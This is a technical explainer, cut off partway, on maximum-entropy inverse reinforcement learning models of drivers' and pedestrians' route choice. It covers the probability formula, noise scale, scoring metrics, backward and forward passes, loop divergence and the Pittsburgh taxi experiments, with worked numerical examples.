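# Maximum-entropy models of human route choice and pedestrian trajectories

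## What the models claim and how they are tested

People who travel between the same two places do not all take the same path, and one person's path may vary from day to day. A maximum-entropy path model describes this variation by giving every possible path a probability that falls exponentially with a weighted sum of measurable properties, such as length, road type and number of turns. Analysts estimate the weights from recorded trips, which machine-learning researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed the model and fitted it to GPS traces from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. Researchers in other fields call the same formula a Boltzmann or noisy-rational model.

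Suppose a driver has three sensible routes from home to the railway station. The ring road route is 9 km with two turns, the main street route is 6 km with four turns, and the side street route is 5 km with four turns. If the driver's earlier trips suggest a cost of 1 unit per kilometre of ring road, 1.5 per kilometre of main street, 2 per kilometre of side street and 0.5 per turn, the three routes cost 10, 11 and 12 units respectively.

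Deterministic baselines always predict a single path. A shortest-path rule predicts the side streets, while a rule that picks the lowest-cost path under the learned costs predicts the ring road. The maximum-entropy model instead gives the ring road a probability of about 0.67, the main streets 0.24 and the side streets 0.09. Its best single prediction is the same as the learned-cost rule's, but it also estimates how often that prediction will be wrong.

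The second claim has a practical motivation. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) cites earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 recorded routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. That figure is evidence against the planner's definition of the best route, but it doesn't by itself show that drivers are unpredictable, because a rule with better costs might have predicted many of the remaining 65%. The tests therefore have to separate the improvement due to better costs from the improvement due to replacing one path with a distribution.

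### States, actions and costs

A real network has too many routes to list by hand, so the model describes a trip as a series of small choices. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the moves available in each, and a penalty for each move.

A *state* is the traveller's current location, usually a road segment on a road network. An *action* is a move onto a connecting segment. The Pittsburgh network has more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. A *path* is a sequence of actions from the origin to the *destination*, which is a state where the trip ends and no further cost is added.

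*Features* are the measurable properties of segments, turns or movements. Ziebart and colleagues sort each Pittsburgh segment by road type, speed and number of lanes, and each transition by how sharply it turns. A path then reduces to 22 totals, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. Multiply each total by its weight, add up the results, and you have the path's *cost*. (Much of the machine-learning literature works with rewards, which are the same numbers with the sign reversed.)

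This model uses the same weights for all trips, whatever their destination, so an analyst can learn the weights from trips to the airport and use them to predict trips to the hospital. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) loosens this assumption. Its model adds a *context*, a list of facts that stay fixed during a trip, such as the destination, the driver and the weather, and can score the same turn differently in different contexts.

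The scheme applies to pedestrians with little change. The model divides the floor plan into small squares. The state is the square the pedestrian stands on, an action is a step to a neighbouring square, and the features can include the distance to the nearest wall. Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) take a similar approach in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, learning costs from features of the environment. Grids are common elsewhere too. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) describes planning-based predictors for vehicles that work on a grid map of the scene.

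A car changing lanes is harder to represent on a grid, because steering and braking vary continuously. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) uses continuous quantities throughout. The state holds the car's position, orientation and velocity, the actions are gas, brake and steering, and the features measure things like speed, deviation from the lane and closeness to other cars. A path is a sequence of control inputs over a fixed number of time steps and doesn't need a set destination. The probability rule is the same as for the road network, but the sum over a countable set of routes becomes an integral over every possible sequence of control inputs. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) also assumes that low-cost sequences are more likely to appear in recorded driving data.

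### What the noise scale does

Written out, the rule is

P(path) = exp(−cost / μ) / Z

where μ is the *noise scale*, also called the temperature, and Z is the *partition function*, the sum of exp(−cost / μ) over all allowed paths. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

For the trip to the station, suppose the three routes are the only ones allowed and μ is 1. The exponentials of −10, −11 and −12 are about 0.0000454, 0.0000167 and 0.0000061, and their sum is 0.0000682. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These probabilities depend only on the differences in cost between the routes. Each extra unit of cost multiplies a route's exponential by about 0.37, so a toll of 100 units on all three routes would reduce every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged.

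Changing μ changes that factor:

| Noise scale | Ring road (cost 10) | Main streets (cost 11) | Side streets (cost 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As μ approaches zero, the model predicts that everyone takes the lowest-cost route. As μ grows, the probability of each of the three routes approaches one third. Changing μ never changes the order of the routes from most to least likely.

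Data on routes alone cannot determine both the noise scale μ and the size of the costs. Doubling both μ and every weight, so that the routes cost 20, 22 and 24, leaves each probability unchanged. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of this literature, lists this trade-off among the reasons learned rewards are not unique. Researchers usually set μ to 1 and let the weights absorb it. Both 2008 papers do this in effect by leaving the noise scale out of their formulas.

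With μ fixed, the model predicts that a given percentage difference in cost affects route choice more on longer trips. If the journey to the station were ten times as long, the routes would cost 100, 110 and 120 units. The second route would still cost 10% more than the first, but the model would give the first a probability above 0.9999. Levine and Koltun describe this as behaviour becoming more deterministic when the stakes are high. It is an empirical question whether drivers respond to absolute differences in this way or to something closer to percentages.

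The meaning of the noise is also unsettled. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the leftover variability to influences their model does not observe, such as a driver's private reasons for disliking a street. Tran and colleagues point out that the same term could represent limited precision in the traveller's choice, or that the analyst may have included it only to make the model smooth, and that these interpretations lead to different forecasts when conditions change. They also treat GPS error separately from all of these, because an error in a recorded location is not evidence that the driver was indecisive.

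### How to score a prediction

Some scores require only a single predicted path, which for a probabilistic model can be its most probable path. *Distance match* is the share of route length that the predicted and actual routes have in common. If the prediction covers 8 km of a 10 km drive, the match is 80%. Another common score is the share of test trips with a distance match of at least 90%. The 10% margin allows for small discrepancies, including those from GPS noise.

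Two predictors with the same average distance match can score very differently on the 90% criterion. If one overlaps 85% of the route on each of ten trips, and another gets eight trips exactly right but overlaps only 25% of the route on the other two, both average 85%. On the 90% criterion, the first scores zero and the second scores 80%. The first may be good enough for estimating traffic on each road, but it is a poor choice for a navigation device that has to identify the driver's actual route.

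*Turn accuracy*, a less demanding measure, is the percentage of next moves a model predicts correctly when given the destination and current position. The score depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Ziebart and colleagues score only intersections with more than one option, and note that in two earlier evaluations 95% and 28% of the "decisions" had a single option. If 95% of decisions have one option and the rest have two, random guessing is right 97.5% of the time on average. A model with high turn accuracy can also predict whole routes poorly, since one wrong turn early on can put the rest of the predicted route on different roads.

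*Log probability* scores the model's distribution itself. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, averaged over the test data. Higher is better, and values are zero or below for a finite set of routes. The model at noise scale 1 scores −0.41 if the driver takes the ring road and −2.41 if the driver takes the side streets.

Suppose ten such drivers set out, and seven take the ring road, two the main streets and one the side streets. The average log probability is −0.94 at noise scale 0.5, −0.81 at scale 1 and −0.88 at scale 2. Distance match would be identical in all three cases, because the ring road is the top prediction each time. Tran and colleagues warn about this kind of failure, in which badly estimated probabilities go unnoticed because the best guess is plausible. It matters when predicting how many cars will take the side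 streets.

A shortest-path rule cannot be included in this comparison because it effectively gives probability 1 to the side streets and 0 to everything else. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one driver on the ring road makes the average minus infinity, however well the rule predicts the other trips. The results table in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* accordingly has "N/A" in the log-probability column for every predictor that gives a single path. An analyst could avoid this by assigning a little probability to other routes, but would have to decide how much and to which ones, and the result would be a different probabilistic model. Some probabilistic models choose from a list of candidate routes drawn up in advance, and the real route may not be on it. Zhao and Liang report no log probability for such models for this reason.

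Papers average log probabilities differently, so comparing them takes some care. Zhao and Liang sum the logarithms over all the link choices in a trip and then average over trips, while *Navigate Like a Cabbie* averages over individual decisions. A trip with 20 link choices, each with a predicted probability of 0.9, scores −2.1 by the first method and −0.11 by the second. The founding paper is also inconsistent, because its main text describes the log probability as an average over the training set, but the caption of its results table refers to withheld paths, and only a score on withheld paths would test prediction.

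Pedestrian and driving studies mostly use *displacement error*, the distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, either averaged over time or taken at the end of the forecast. It suits continuous tracks because no two people follow exactly the same line. But it can give an impossible forecast the same score as a plausible one. If a pedestrian is equally likely to pass one metre to the left or right of the centre of a pillar, a forecast of "left" is wrong by 0 or 2 metres, which averages to 1. A forecast straight through the pillar is wrong by 1 metre every time.

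*Destination error* is used for a different task, predicting where a trip will end from its beginning. Ziebart and colleagues give the model between 10% and 90% of a taxi route, without indicating what fraction of the trip this is, and measure the distance in kilometres from the predicted to the true destination. When a model assigns probabilities to several destinations, the prediction can be either the most probable one or the probability-weighted average of their positions, and the two can be far apart. When the candidates are a short fixed list, the share of correct predictions can be used instead of distance.

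### What the model has not seen

All of these scores can make a model look better than it is if the test trips resemble the ones used for fitting. A *held-out path* is a trip that the analyst sets aside for testing only, and analysts can choose it in more than one way.

The most common test splits the recorded trips at random. Zhao and Liang, for instance, divide their Shanghai taxi trips into five equal parts and test on each part in turn, training on trips drawn from the others. This measures how well a model predicts new trips between familiar places. Tran and colleagues think such splits are often inadequate, because the same traveller, destination and nearby roads can appear in both the training and test data. A model could then do well just by repeating popular routes it had stored.

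Zhao and Liang also run a harder test, with destinations that never appear in the training data. A table of past turns for each destination has no entries for these trips, but a model that assigns costs to road features can still compute paths, provided the costs are stable from one destination to the next. The model is given the destination in this test, unlike in the guessing task above, where the destination is hidden but may have appeared in training. Tran and colleagues would also exclude the links near the test destinations from training, because trips to a neighbouring address can otherwise reveal much of the correct route.

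In the third kind of test, the network changes because a road closes, a toll is introduced, or the model is applied to another city. Learned costs hold the most promise here. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* claims in its abstract that its method generalises to physical changes in the environment and to entirely different environments. For roads, Tran and colleagues suggest testing this kind of claim by fitting the model to data from before the change and, without refitting, comparing its predictions with what travellers did afterwards. Where no such natural experiment exists, they suggest using artificial networks in which the true preferences are known.

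Zhao and Liang delete one link from their map of Shanghai, recompute the features and show how the predicted routes change. The new routes look sensible, but this test requires actual detours to compare them with, and Zhao and Liang acknowledge that they have none because the road was never closed. A real closure would also complicate the comparison, because other drivers would divert and change the travel times on the alternative routes. Tran and colleagues found much less transport evidence on actual interventions and on transfer between networks than on prediction within a single network.

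## How path probabilities are derived, computed and fitted

*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) uses a network small enough to check by hand. Four routes lead from node 1 to node 4, with lengths of 2, 3, 4 and 6, taken here as kilometres. Suppose that of ten drivers, five take the 2 km route, three the 3 km route, two the 4 km route and none the 6 km route, so they drive 2.7 km on average. The maximum-entropy method derives a cost per kilometre from that average.

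### Where the exponential comes from

Ziebart and colleagues begin by requiring each feature's average under the model to equal its average in the recorded trips, as Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004. If travellers judge routes by a weighted sum of those features, the average of that sum is then the same for the model and the travellers, whatever the true weights are. For example, if simulated and real drivers both average 2.7 km, their average weighted distances match whether the weight per kilometre is one or ten. The match is no longer guaranteed if drivers care about something missing from the feature list.

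Many distributions meet the requirement. Sending 82.5% of drivers down the 2 km route and 17.5% down the 6 km route also gives an average of 2.7 km, although nobody took the long route. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes set out in 1957. Entropy, −Σ P log P, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one route is certain and largest when all routes are equally likely. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those with the right averages, because any other would favour some routes without any basis in the averages.

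Write f(ζ) for the feature totals of a route ζ, and f̃ for the observed averages. The problem is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1.

The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, w for the features and ν for the total probability, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 − w·f(ζ) − ν = 0.

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(−w·f(ζ)) times a constant that is the same for every route. The probabilities must add up to one, so the constant is 1/Z, and

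P(ζ) = exp(−w·f(ζ)) / Z.

The product w·f(ζ) is the cost of route ζ, and the multipliers are the cost weights when the noise scale is set to 1. For the ten drivers, the weight is about 0.68 per kilometre, and the four routes have probabilities of 54.7%, 27.7%, 14.0% and 3.6%. The entropy of this distribution is 1.08, compared with 1.03 for the observed shares and 0.46 for the split between the shortest and longest routes.

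The derivation concerns what an analyst may assume and gives no evidence that drivers behave this way. Its result also depends on the choice of a reference distribution. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) recast the problem as staying as close as possible to this distribution while matching the averages. On an ordinary road network their reference gives every path equal weight, but they note that a related method uses a baseline pattern of behaviour instead. If the reference assumed that drivers turn at random at each junction, the same ten trips would give different probabilities.

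### From matching averages to maximum likelihood

The same weights also make the recorded trips as probable as possible. Under the exponential formula, the average log probability of the recorded trips is

L(w) = −w·f̃ − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z with respect to a cost weight is minus the model's expected total for that feature, so the slope of L is the expected total minus the observed total. For reward weights, it is the observed total minus the expected total. If drivers cover more kilometres than the model predicts, the cost weight on distance is too high and should fall. The slope is zero when the two totals agree, which is the constraint from the entropy problem.

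The surface is easy to climb. Its second derivative with respect to a weight is minus the variance of that feature across routes, so L curves downwards or stays flat and has no false peaks. (The top can still be flat, in which case several sets of weights fit equally well.)

Observed averages come from a limited sample, so a model that matches them exactly would fit some of the noise. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that allowing each average a margin of error has the same effect as penalising the absolute size of its weight. This penalty tends to give features with little support in the data a weight of zero.

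### The backward and forward passes

Each step of the fitting requires the expected feature totals, which are sums over all routes. A grid of ten blocks by ten has only 220 links, but a driver can cross it by 184,756 different routes without doubling back. Dynamic programming can compute the totals by working through the links instead of the individual routes.

In Zimmermann and Frejinger's network, node 1 has two direct roads to node 4, of 2 and 6 km, and a 1 km road to node 2. Node 2 has a 2 km road to node 4 and a 1.5 km road to node 3, which has a 1.5 km road to node 4. The cost is initially 1 per kilometre.

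The backward pass starts at the destination and computes the partition function from each node. For each road out of a node, multiply exp(−cost of the road) by the total already found at its far end, then add up the results:

- Node 4: 1, because the trip is over.
- Node 3: exp(−1.5) × 1 = 0.2231.
- Node 2: exp(−2) × 1 + exp(−1.5) × 0.2231 = 0.1851.
- Node 1: exp(−2) × 1 + exp(−6) × 1 + exp(−1) × 0.1851 = 0.2059.

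The logarithms of these totals are the *soft values*, which are 0 at node 4, −1.500 at node 3, −1.687 at node 2 and −1.580 at node 1. Nodes 1 and 2 are both 2 km from the destination by the shortest route, but node 1 has the higher soft value because more alternatives lead out of it.

The soft values, written V, give the probability of each move:

P(move) = exp(−cost of the move + V(next node) − V(current node)).

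At node 1, the road to node 2 has probability exp(−1 − 1.687 + 1.580) = 0.331. The forward pass then starts with one driver at node 1 and divides the flow at each node according to these probabilities. Node 2 receives 0.331 of a driver, and a fraction 0.269 of that flow continues to node 3.

| Road | Length (km) | Probability at its start | Expected uses per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, short | 2 | 0.657 | 0.657 |
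| 1 to 4, long | 6 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.331 | 0.331 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.242 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.5 | 0.269 | 0.089 |
| 3 to 4 | 1.5 | 1.000 | 0.089 |

Multiplying each length by its expected uses and adding the results gives an expected distance of 2.468 km. The ten drivers averaged 2.7 km, so the slope of the average log probability with respect to the cost weight is 2.468 − 2.7 = −0.232. With a step size of 0.5, the weight moves from 1 to 0.884. Running both passes again gives an expected distance of 2.54 km, and the average log probability of the ten trips rises from −1.120 to −1.097. Further steps bring the weight to 0.68 and the average log probability to −1.080.

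Even then, the model assigns a probability of 3.6% to a road that nobody took and 54.7% to one that half the drivers took. Distance is its only feature, so the model is fitted only to the average distance, which it matches exactly. A closer fit to the route shares would need another feature, such as the number of turns.

Multiplying the move probabilities along a route also gives the route's probability under the original formula. The route through node 2 alone has probability 0.331 × 0.731 = 0.242. In terms of soft values, this is exp(−1 + V(2) − V(1)) × exp(−2 + V(4) − V(2)). The two V(2) terms cancel and V(4) is zero, which leaves exp(−3 − V(1)), or the exponential of minus the route's cost, divided by the partition function. On longer routes, every intermediate soft value cancels in the same way. Choosing one road at a time with these probabilities therefore gives the same distribution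 over routes as choosing a complete route at once. Transport researchers independently developed an equivalent model, the recursive logit.

### Soft values against the best remaining path

A simpler rule replaces the soft value with the cost of the best path from the next node onwards. The probability of a move then falls exponentially with the cost of the move plus the cost of that path. Several early inverse reinforcement learning methods used this rule.

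Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the maximum-entropy model and the rule based on the best remaining path with three routes of equal cost from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own, while routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and divide later. The maximum-entropy model gives each route one third, so the shared stretch gets two thirds because it leads to two routes. Under the other rule, the probability of each first move depends only on its best continuation. The best continuations are equal here, so each first move gets 50%, which leaves route 3 with 50% and routes 1 and 2 with 25% each. If the three routes meet again only at B, this rule would give each one third on the return trip over the same roads.

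Sequence-model researchers call this effect *label bias*. Routes compete only with others still open at the same junction, so a route through many junctions loses probability at each one. The highest-cost route can even become the most probable. If routes 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 10, 10.1 and 10.2, the local rule assigns them probabilities of 29%, 26% and 45%, while the maximum-entropy model assigns 37%, 33% and 30%.

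Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), also object on practical grounds that fitting the local rule by maximum likelihood is not a convex problem, so the search can stop at a local maximum that is not the best fit. Neither objection settles which rule describes people better. If routes 1 and 2 are identical except for the last hundred metres, a driver may well regard them as one option, and an even split between the shared stretch and route 3 is then quite plausible.

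The local rule also takes much less computation, because it needs only a shortest-path search. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) presents a method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, that allows models between the local rule and the maximum-entropy model. It uses soft values for a set number of moves and then assumes that the traveller follows the single best path. The method is the maximum-entropy model when the number of soft moves is unlimited, the local rule when it is one, and a deterministic planner when it is zero.

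### When loops make the sum infinite

The backward pass above relied on having an order in which to visit the nodes. Real road networks contain loops, and a driver could in principle go round one any number of times. Zimmermann and Frejinger add a 1 km road from node 3 back to node 1. Node 1 now needs the total at node 2, which needs the total at node 3, which needs the total at node 1. Writing z for the totals gives three equations with three unknowns:

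z₁ = exp(−2) + exp(−6) + exp(−1) z₂

z₂ = exp(−2) + exp(−1.5) z₃

z₃ = exp(−1.5) + exp(−1) z₁

The solution has z₁ = 0.2123, a little above the earlier 0.2059. Each circuit adds 3.5 to a route's cost, which multiplies the route's weight by e^−3.5, or about 0.03. The four routes without a loop have a combined probability of 97%, and routes with two or more circuits have a combined probability of 0.09%.

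For large networks, one can guess the totals and repeat the backward step until they settle, instead of solving the equations. The usual guess is zero everywhere except the destination. Each round then carries information one link further from the destination, so reaching every place takes at least as many rounds as there are links across the network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* instead starts from the value of the best path from each place, which is always closer to the answer. At node 1 of the example, the starting value is −2 and the soft value is about −1.5.

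*Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes a layout with only two loops in which some specifications have no finite solution. A junction leads to two side roads, and each side road leads either to the destination or back to the junction. Suppose every link has a cost of 0.3. There are two routes that never return to the junction, four that return once, eight that return twice, and so on. Each additional return doubles the number of routes but multiplies the weight of each route by exp(−0.6) = 0.549, which is more than half. These groups of routes therefore contribute 1.10, 1.20, 1.32 and so on to the partition function Z, and the sum is infinite even though every link has a positive cost. A program that solved the equations without checking for this would give a Z of about −11, which has no real logarithm.

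The sum is finite here if each link has a cost above 0.347. Just above that threshold, the model is well defined but its predictions are absurd. At a link cost of 0.4, it predicts that a traveller returns to the junction nearly nine times on average before arriving. At a link cost of 1, the average is 0.37.

For a general network, the condition is that the matrix whose entries are the exponentials of minus the link costs has a largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, below one (Oyama, 2022, *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*). Mai and Frejinger give a simpler check, which is that the exponentials on the links out of each place add up to less than one. Passing this check guarantees a solution, but some networks that fail it also have one. In the two-loop example, the check requires a link cost above 0.693, twice what is necessary.

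Ziebart and colleagues note that because recorded trips end, the best-fitting weights must give a finite sum. If travellers in the two-loop network turned back 0.1 times on average, the fitted link cost would be about 1.55, well above the threshold. Oyama explains that an optimiser may still try infeasible weights during the search, even when both its starting point and the answer are feasible. Features that people like, such as greenery along a street, increase this risk because they lower the cost of repeating a loop.

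Transport researchers often respond by leaving out attractive features and adding a large penalty for U-turns. Oyama calls these measures ad hoc and shows that they do not always work. Ziebart and colleagues restrict the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which also speeds up the computation. But any recorded trip outside that class then has probability zero.

Oyama's remedy limits the number of moves. Each state combines the traveller's place with the number of moves already made, and the model excludes states from which the traveller could not reach the destination within the limit. Every sum then has finitely many terms. In the two-loop network with link costs of 0.3 and a limit of four moves, Z is 2.30. The model still gives a 52% chance of turning back once, so limiting the moves keeps Z finite but does not necessarily make the behaviour realistic. The analyst has to choose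 the limit, for example from the longest detours in the data, and Oyama warns that the estimated weights may then no longer be guaranteed to converge on the true ones.

The third remedy, discounting, multiplies the next place's soft value by a number below one at each step, so the recursion always has a finite solution. The literal sum over routes can still be infinite, although the founding paper lists discounted rewards among the cases where the partition function always converges. For example, with link costs of 0.3 and a discount of 0.9 per move, no route in the two-loop network has a total discounted cost above 3, so the sum over its infinitely many routes is infinite. The discounted recursion has a finite solution because it no longer computes that sum. Tran and colleagues point out that the cancellation that turned single moves into a distribution over whole paths does not carry over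 unchanged. Discounting also implies that travellers care less about distant parts of their route, and Oyama doubts that they do so to any great extent on ordinary networks.

### Inferring the destination from a partial route

So far the analyst has known where each traveller was going. If the destination is hidden, Bayes' rule recovers a probability for each candidate from the part of the route already driven. Write Z(A→D) for the partition function from A to destination D. Among all routes from A to D, those that begin with a particular stretch from A to B have a combined probability of

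exp(−cost of the stretch) × Z(B→D) / Z(A→D).

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of D. The cost of the stretch is the same for every candidate and drops out, which leaves

P(D | stretch from A to B) ∝ P(D) × Z(B→D) / Z(A→D).

The ratio compares the prospects of reaching D from the current position with those from the start. It is high for destinations that the driver has approached efficiently and low for those that are no closer than they were at the start.

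In the four-node network without the loop, at a cost of 1 per kilometre, a driver starts at node 1 and takes the road to node 2. The prior probability that the driver is bound for node 3 is 0.2, and for node 4 it is 0.8. The ratio is exp(−1.5) / exp(−2.5) = 2.718 for node 3 and 0.1851 / 0.2059 = 0.899 for node 4. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.544 and 0.719, and normalising these raises the probability of node 3 from 20% to 43%. Node 4 remains more likely only because of its prior, which the analyst has to estimate separately, usually from past trips.

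One backward pass per candidate destination gives both partition functions. The formula assumes the driver had a single destination from the start, so a detour to collect a passenger would count as evidence against the true destination.

### When outcomes are random

On a road map, a driver's choice of turn determines the next road. In settings where chance partly decides the result of an action, the formula for path probabilities needs more thought.

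Suppose a driver can take an inland road at a cost of 6 or head for a swing bridge that is open to traffic half the time. The bridge trip costs 2 if the bridge is open and 12 if it is closed, an average of 7. The 2008 paper extends the path formula by multiplying each path's exponential by the probability of its chance events. The bridge then has a total weight of 0.5 × exp(−2) + 0.5 × exp(−12) = 0.0677, against 0.0025 for the inland road, so the model predicts that 96% of drivers head for the bridge despite its higher average cost. Nearly all of the bridge's weight comes from the path on which it is open, so the model predicts that drivers who head for the bridge will almost always find it open, as if they could choose its state.

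The 2009 paper moves the average over outcomes inside the exponent. Ziebart and others developed the idea in 2010 into the principle of *maximum causal entropy*, which maximises the entropy of each choice given only what the traveller knows at the time. The bridge now has a weight of exp(−7) and the other route exp(−6), so 27% of drivers head for the bridge. The two versions give the same probabilities when every action has a certain outcome, so the distinction matters little for the road networks and floor plans in most route studies.

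Snoswell and colleagues prove that, among the distributions that match the observed feature averages, the 2008 version is the closest to the one that chance events alone would produce. They also find that the published algorithms compute its expected feature totals only approximately when outcomes are random. To prove this, they use an example in which every action lands the traveller on a random square. The 2008 forward pass predicts that all squares are equally busy, while the path distribution favours squares with high rewards. An observer of such a world would see equal use, so the proof shows that the algorithm disagrees with the path distribution, but not that the algorithm predicts badly.

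Their experiment is more direct evidence that the discrepancy affects learning. It used 50 paths generated by a computed optimal strategy on FrozenLake, a standard test problem with 16 squares and random slips. It measured how much value is lost by planning with the learned rewards instead of the true ones. The average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for a 2010 revision. The gap may not be as wide for human data, since this was one small problem with an artificial traveller.

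The exact algorithm has to allow for trips of different lengths, and in its basic form its computing time grows with the square of the longest trip's length. Snoswell and colleagues make the time grow linearly by adding a zero-cost dummy state where shorter trips stay until the longest one has finished. This made fitting about 10 times faster on FrozenLake and about 100 times faster on a larger version. They also advise storing logarithms throughout, because a route with a cost of 800 has an exponential of e^−800, which double precision rounds to zero. Subtracting the largest exponent before summing avoids this problem.

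## Predicting the turns, routes and destinations of Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum-entropy route model in a short 2007 abstract. They proposed using it to learn from taxi drivers' knowledge of their city and recommend routes that avoid traffic as the drivers do. The two 2008 papers both use GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh, but neither measures whether the recommended routes are good. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes this as difficult to assess and instead tests three kinds of prediction: the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of an unfinished trip.

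### From GPS readings to trips

The drivers carried GPS loggers for about three months and covered more than 100,000 miles in over 3,000 hours. Their experience ranged from one month to 40 years, with a median of nine years, and all had lived in the area for at least 15 years.

The loggers recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds. At 30 miles an hour, a taxi travels 80 to 130 metres in that time, so it can pass a junction between readings. Ziebart and colleagues worked out which roads the taxis had used with a *particle filter*, a program that simulates many vehicles on the road network and concentrates on the ones that best match the readings. The simulated vehicles change speed about as often and as sharply as real ones. An error model describes how far a reading is likely to be from the vehicle's true position.

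The researchers then split each driver's record into trips, ending one trip and starting another when the taxi had barely moved for some time. This is difficult with taxis because a driver may stop just long enough to let a passenger out, which looks much like waiting at a long red light. If the program misses a drop-off, it joins two trips into one with a strange detour, and if it mistakes a red light for a drop-off, it records a false destination.

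This produced about 13,000 trips. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of them for having fewer than ten road segments, being too noisy or being "too cyclic". They don't say how many trips each criterion removed, which matters because the last one favours the model. The model assumes that drivers prefer efficient routes, so it predicts badly when a taxi loops around looking for a fare. The scores below therefore apply only to trips that appeared to have a destination.

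*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses only the 22 road and turn totals. It trains on 20% of the remaining trips and tests on the other 80% (7,403 trips). *Navigate Like a Cabbie* trains on 80% and tests on 20%, and its model has far more weights. Each of the roughly 300,000 road segments has its own adjustable weight, to account for things the road database leaves out. Other weights apply only at certain times, such as the morning rush hour or the weekend. The model also uses reports of accidents, congestion and closures, which the researchers collected from Yahoo's traffic service every 15 minutes. Because a model with so many weights could memorise the training trips, the fitting penalises large weights.

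The extra features came partly from asking the drivers. On a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence), they rated accidents at 4.50, construction at 4.42, time of day at 4.31, sporting events at 4.27 and weather at 3.62. The model has no feature for sporting events or weather.

### Separating the costs from the distribution

The 22-feature study gave each predictor the origin and destination of every test trip and compared the predictor's single best path with the one the driver took.

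| Predictor | Distance match | Trips matching at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest path by road speed | 72.38% | 43.12% | N/A |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | N/A |
| Local rule, most probable path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Local rule's weights, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | N/A |
| Maximum-entropy model | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The fastest-path predictor assigns each mile a lower penalty on faster roads and picks the path with the lowest total, without learning from the drivers. *Maximum margin planning*, a method from 2006, learns its penalties by looking for weights that give each recorded route a lower total than its alternatives by a clear margin. The local rule judges each turn by the best path remaining after it.

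The maximum-entropy model's distance match is 6.41 percentage points above the fastest path's, but only part of that gain comes from its distribution over paths. Its most probable path is also the best-scoring path under its weights, so the last two rows of the table both evaluate a best-scoring path and differ only in how the weights were obtained. Fitting the weights with the maximum-entropy model adds 1.05 points. An ordinary shortest-path search using the local rule's weights gives the other 5.36 points.

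Of those 5.36 points, maximum margin planning, which learns costs without using probabilities, accounts for 2.91. The local rule's weights add the remaining 2.45, so a probabilistic model seems to help with learning the costs even if the prediction is a single path. A plausible reason, given by Ziebart and colleagues, is that the margin method has difficulty when no set of weights makes the recorded routes clearly lower-cost than the rest. This happens often with real drivers, who make mistakes and respond to things that the features don't capture. A probabilistic model can treat an odd trip as improbable without changing the weights to make it optimal.

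The pattern is similar on the stricter criterion. The share of trips matching at least 90% rises by 9.86 points in all, and the local rule's weights account for 7.63 of those points. The local rule does worse, by less than half a point on either measure, when it predicts its own most probable path, which label bias can make different from the path that scores best under its weights.

Log probability measures how much probability each model gave to the routes drivers actually took. It averaged −6.85 for the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 for the local rule, so the maximum-entropy model gave these routes nearly three times as much probability, by geometric average. Both models still gave the average route a very low probability, about 1 in 940 under the maximum-entropy model and 1 in 2,700 under the local rule.

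Two details of the calculation make this gap harder to interpret. The paper is inconsistent about whether the log probabilities come from training trips or withheld ones, but this probably matters little, since a model with so few weights can't memorise much of some 1,850 training trips. It matters more that Ziebart and colleagues restricted the maximum-entropy model to reasonably good paths, while the local rule gives some probability to every turn on the network. If they also computed the log probabilities under this restriction, some of the maximum-entropy model's lead would come from dividing its probability among fewer paths.

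The paper reports that the model's improvements on all three measures are significant at the 1% level. It doesn't describe the test or say whether the test accounted for all the trips coming from only 25 drivers. If many of the several thousand trips repeat the same habits, they provide less information than the same number of independent trips would.

### Predicting the next turn

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* tests its larger model, with the destination known, on 55,725 withheld decisions at junctions with more than one option. Random guessing, with U-turns excluded, gets 46.4% right.

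The main alternatives are *Markov models*, which predict a turn by looking up what drivers did at the same junction on earlier trips and picking the most common choice. They can limit the lookup to trips that match the current one in some respect, such as the last few road segments or the destination.
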